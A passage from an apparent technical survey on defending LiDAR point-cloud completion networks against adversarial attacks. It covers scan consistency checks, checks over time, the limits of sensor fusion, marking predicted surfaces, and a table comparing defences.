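Other checks examine the network's output without changing the network. PointCA's altered scan still looks like a chair, but the output looks like a table. A program could detect this mismatch by measuring how far each scanned point is from the completed surface. Points on the chair's backrest would have no surface nearby. PCN doesn't preserve its input exactly, so the program would need a threshold based on normal completions.

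The free-space map described earlier allows a second check, for completed points in space that the beams crossed. For completed point $i$, let $\rho_i$ be its distance from the sensor and $r_i$ the measured distance along the nearest beam. The point is suspicious if

$$\rho_i<r_i-\tau$$

where $\tau$ allows for measurement error. If a beam passed beside the chair and hit a wall 3 metres away, a completed tabletop at 2 metres can't be real. This requires the full scan, including the background, whereas object-level networks usually receive only the points on the object.

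An attacker could add both checks to the optimisation, but the attack would then have to leave the visible side intact and change only hidden parts. This restriction would prevent many of the errors seen in the PointCA tests, but a robot could still close its gripper on a rear surface that isn't there.

A third check uses the physics of the sensor to test the input. Every real LiDAR point lies along a beam, and a solid object stops the beams that hit it. PointCA can move points sideways, off their beams. At 2 metres, a 2-centimetre sideways shift changes the angle by 0.6 degrees, more than the spacing between neighbouring beams in many LiDAR units. The check would have to run before any software rescales or resamples the scan, and it would fail against an attacker who moves points only along their beams.

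### Checks over time

Many sensor attacks are either imprecise or hard to sustain from scan to scan. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, consistency checks exploit this by looking for objects that flicker, move implausibly or violate the physics of laser light. They work best outdoors, where the surroundings have many features to compare.

Checking whether a completion network's output stays the same between scans is an unreliable way to detect attacks. A good network revises its prediction as the sensor sees more of the object, and the same perturbation may appear in every scan and keep a wrong output stable. A better test is to store the predicted rear surface and compare it with the measurements once the robot has moved far enough to see it, although that may be too late for a car driving past a parked van.

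Lang and colleagues' detector is 60 to 69 percent accurate on attacked shape outputs, which is a weak starting point. They did not measure detection delay on a sequence of scans.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection. A hypothetical check that catches 70 percent of attacked scans and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones would raise 1,800 false alarms per hour at 10 scans per second. If the system waits for three alarms in a row, the number falls to about 4 or 5, but detecting an attack then takes an average of about six scans, or 0.6 seconds. A car at 15 metres per second travels 9 metres in that time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In reality, one difficult object could trigger an alarm in every scan, so false alarms would be more common.

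### Where sensor fusion fails

A camera image can reveal a false completion if the predicted shape extends beyond the object's outline. It reveals little about errors in depth, because a car 4 metres long and one 6 metres long can look the same from directly behind.

Frustum attacks exploit this weakness in object detectors. A car's outline in an image corresponds to a volume of space that widens with distance from the camera. An attacker can inject LiDAR points at a different distance within this volume that still agree with the image. Zhang and colleagues cite such an attack, which alters only the LiDAR data but dominates the combined result. However, they also report that fusion makes systems more robust to single-sensor attacks in benchmarks.

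Few researchers have attacked the fusion step itself. In the review by Khan and colleagues, only 7 of 48 studies did so, and most of these manipulated a single sensor. Khan and colleagues criticise researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor and then recommend fusion without testing whether it would help.

Khan and colleagues also simulated a coordinated attack in which an infrared laser creates a pedestrian-like pattern in the camera image while a second device adds matching LiDAR points. They report that it can produce false objects with high confidence, but they pasted image patches and points into the data instead of using lasers, and left out the infrared filters of car cameras. A real attacker would also need to align the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, in which time a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves up to 75 centimetres.

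A second vehicle with a view of the hidden side could provide better evidence than a second sensor in the same place. Zhang and colleagues describe defences that compare LiDAR data between vehicles, but these depend on a good connection and on trusting the other vehicle.

### Keeping predictions marked as predictions

A completed cloud does not distinguish surfaces the scanner measured from those the network predicted. Software could label each completed point as measured if it lies close to a scanned point and as predicted otherwise. A planner could then use predictions to add caution but never to reduce it, by slowing down for predicted obstacles and treating space that is only predicted to be empty as unknown.

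For a car passing a parked van, this rule would stop an attack from making the hidden space look safe. It can't stop the car from braking for a false surface. It also gives up some of the benefit of completion, because the car slows down even when the network correctly predicts empty space.

### The defences compared

The table includes the filters and the corruption training from earlier sections. "Not tested" refers to the studies discussed here.

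| Defence | Evidence on completion | Cost on clean data | Run time | Resistance to adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOR filter | PointCA on four networks, S-NRE of 1.47 to 2.63 remained | Error up 8 to 20% | One neighbour search per scan | Failed on a classifier as part of DUP-Net, not tested on completion |
| Learned cleaning (APC) | None | Classifier accuracy down 1 point on ModelNet40 | 0.002 s | Not tested |
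| Training on ordinary corruption | Seven networks, but no attacks | AdaPoinTr's error up 25% | No extra time | Not tested |
| PGD training | PCN, attacked error down 13% | Error down 2% on familiar objects, up 11% on unfamiliar ones | No extra time | Partial against five-step PGD, PointCA not tested |
| PMPD training | PCN, attacked error down 4% | Error down 5% on familiar objects, up 8% on unfamiliar ones | No extra time | Little against five-step PGD, PointCA not tested |
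| MAPR, MRPD and 3D-ANC | None | MAPR: accuracy from 5 points lower to 4 points higher than standard training. MRPD: from 5 points lower to 1 point higher than adversarial training. 3D-ANC: 1 point higher than standard training on PointNet | No extra time for MRPD, little for 3D-ANC, geometric features for MAPR | Existing attacks only in the main tests |
| Certified smoothing | None found for point clouds | Noise or small subsets remove detail | Many network runs | Proven, but only within a small limit |
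| Scan, free-space and beam checks | None | False alarms not measured | One lookup per point | Attacks on hidden surfaces can pass |
| Checks over time | None | False alarms not measured | Several scans | A steady attack can pass |
| Camera agreement | None | Depends on calibration | Needs a second sensor | Frustum and coordinated attacks can pass |
| Marked predictions | None | More cautious planning | Very little | Protects against false empty space, not false obstacles |

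Filtering and adversarial training, the two options tested under attack, both have results on PCN and could be combined. Alonso and colleagues found that SOR improved adversarially trained classifiers in all ten of their comparisons. On a completion network, the filter might also delete sparse regions that the network had learned to use during adversarial training, so the combination needs its own test against an attack that accounts for both defences.
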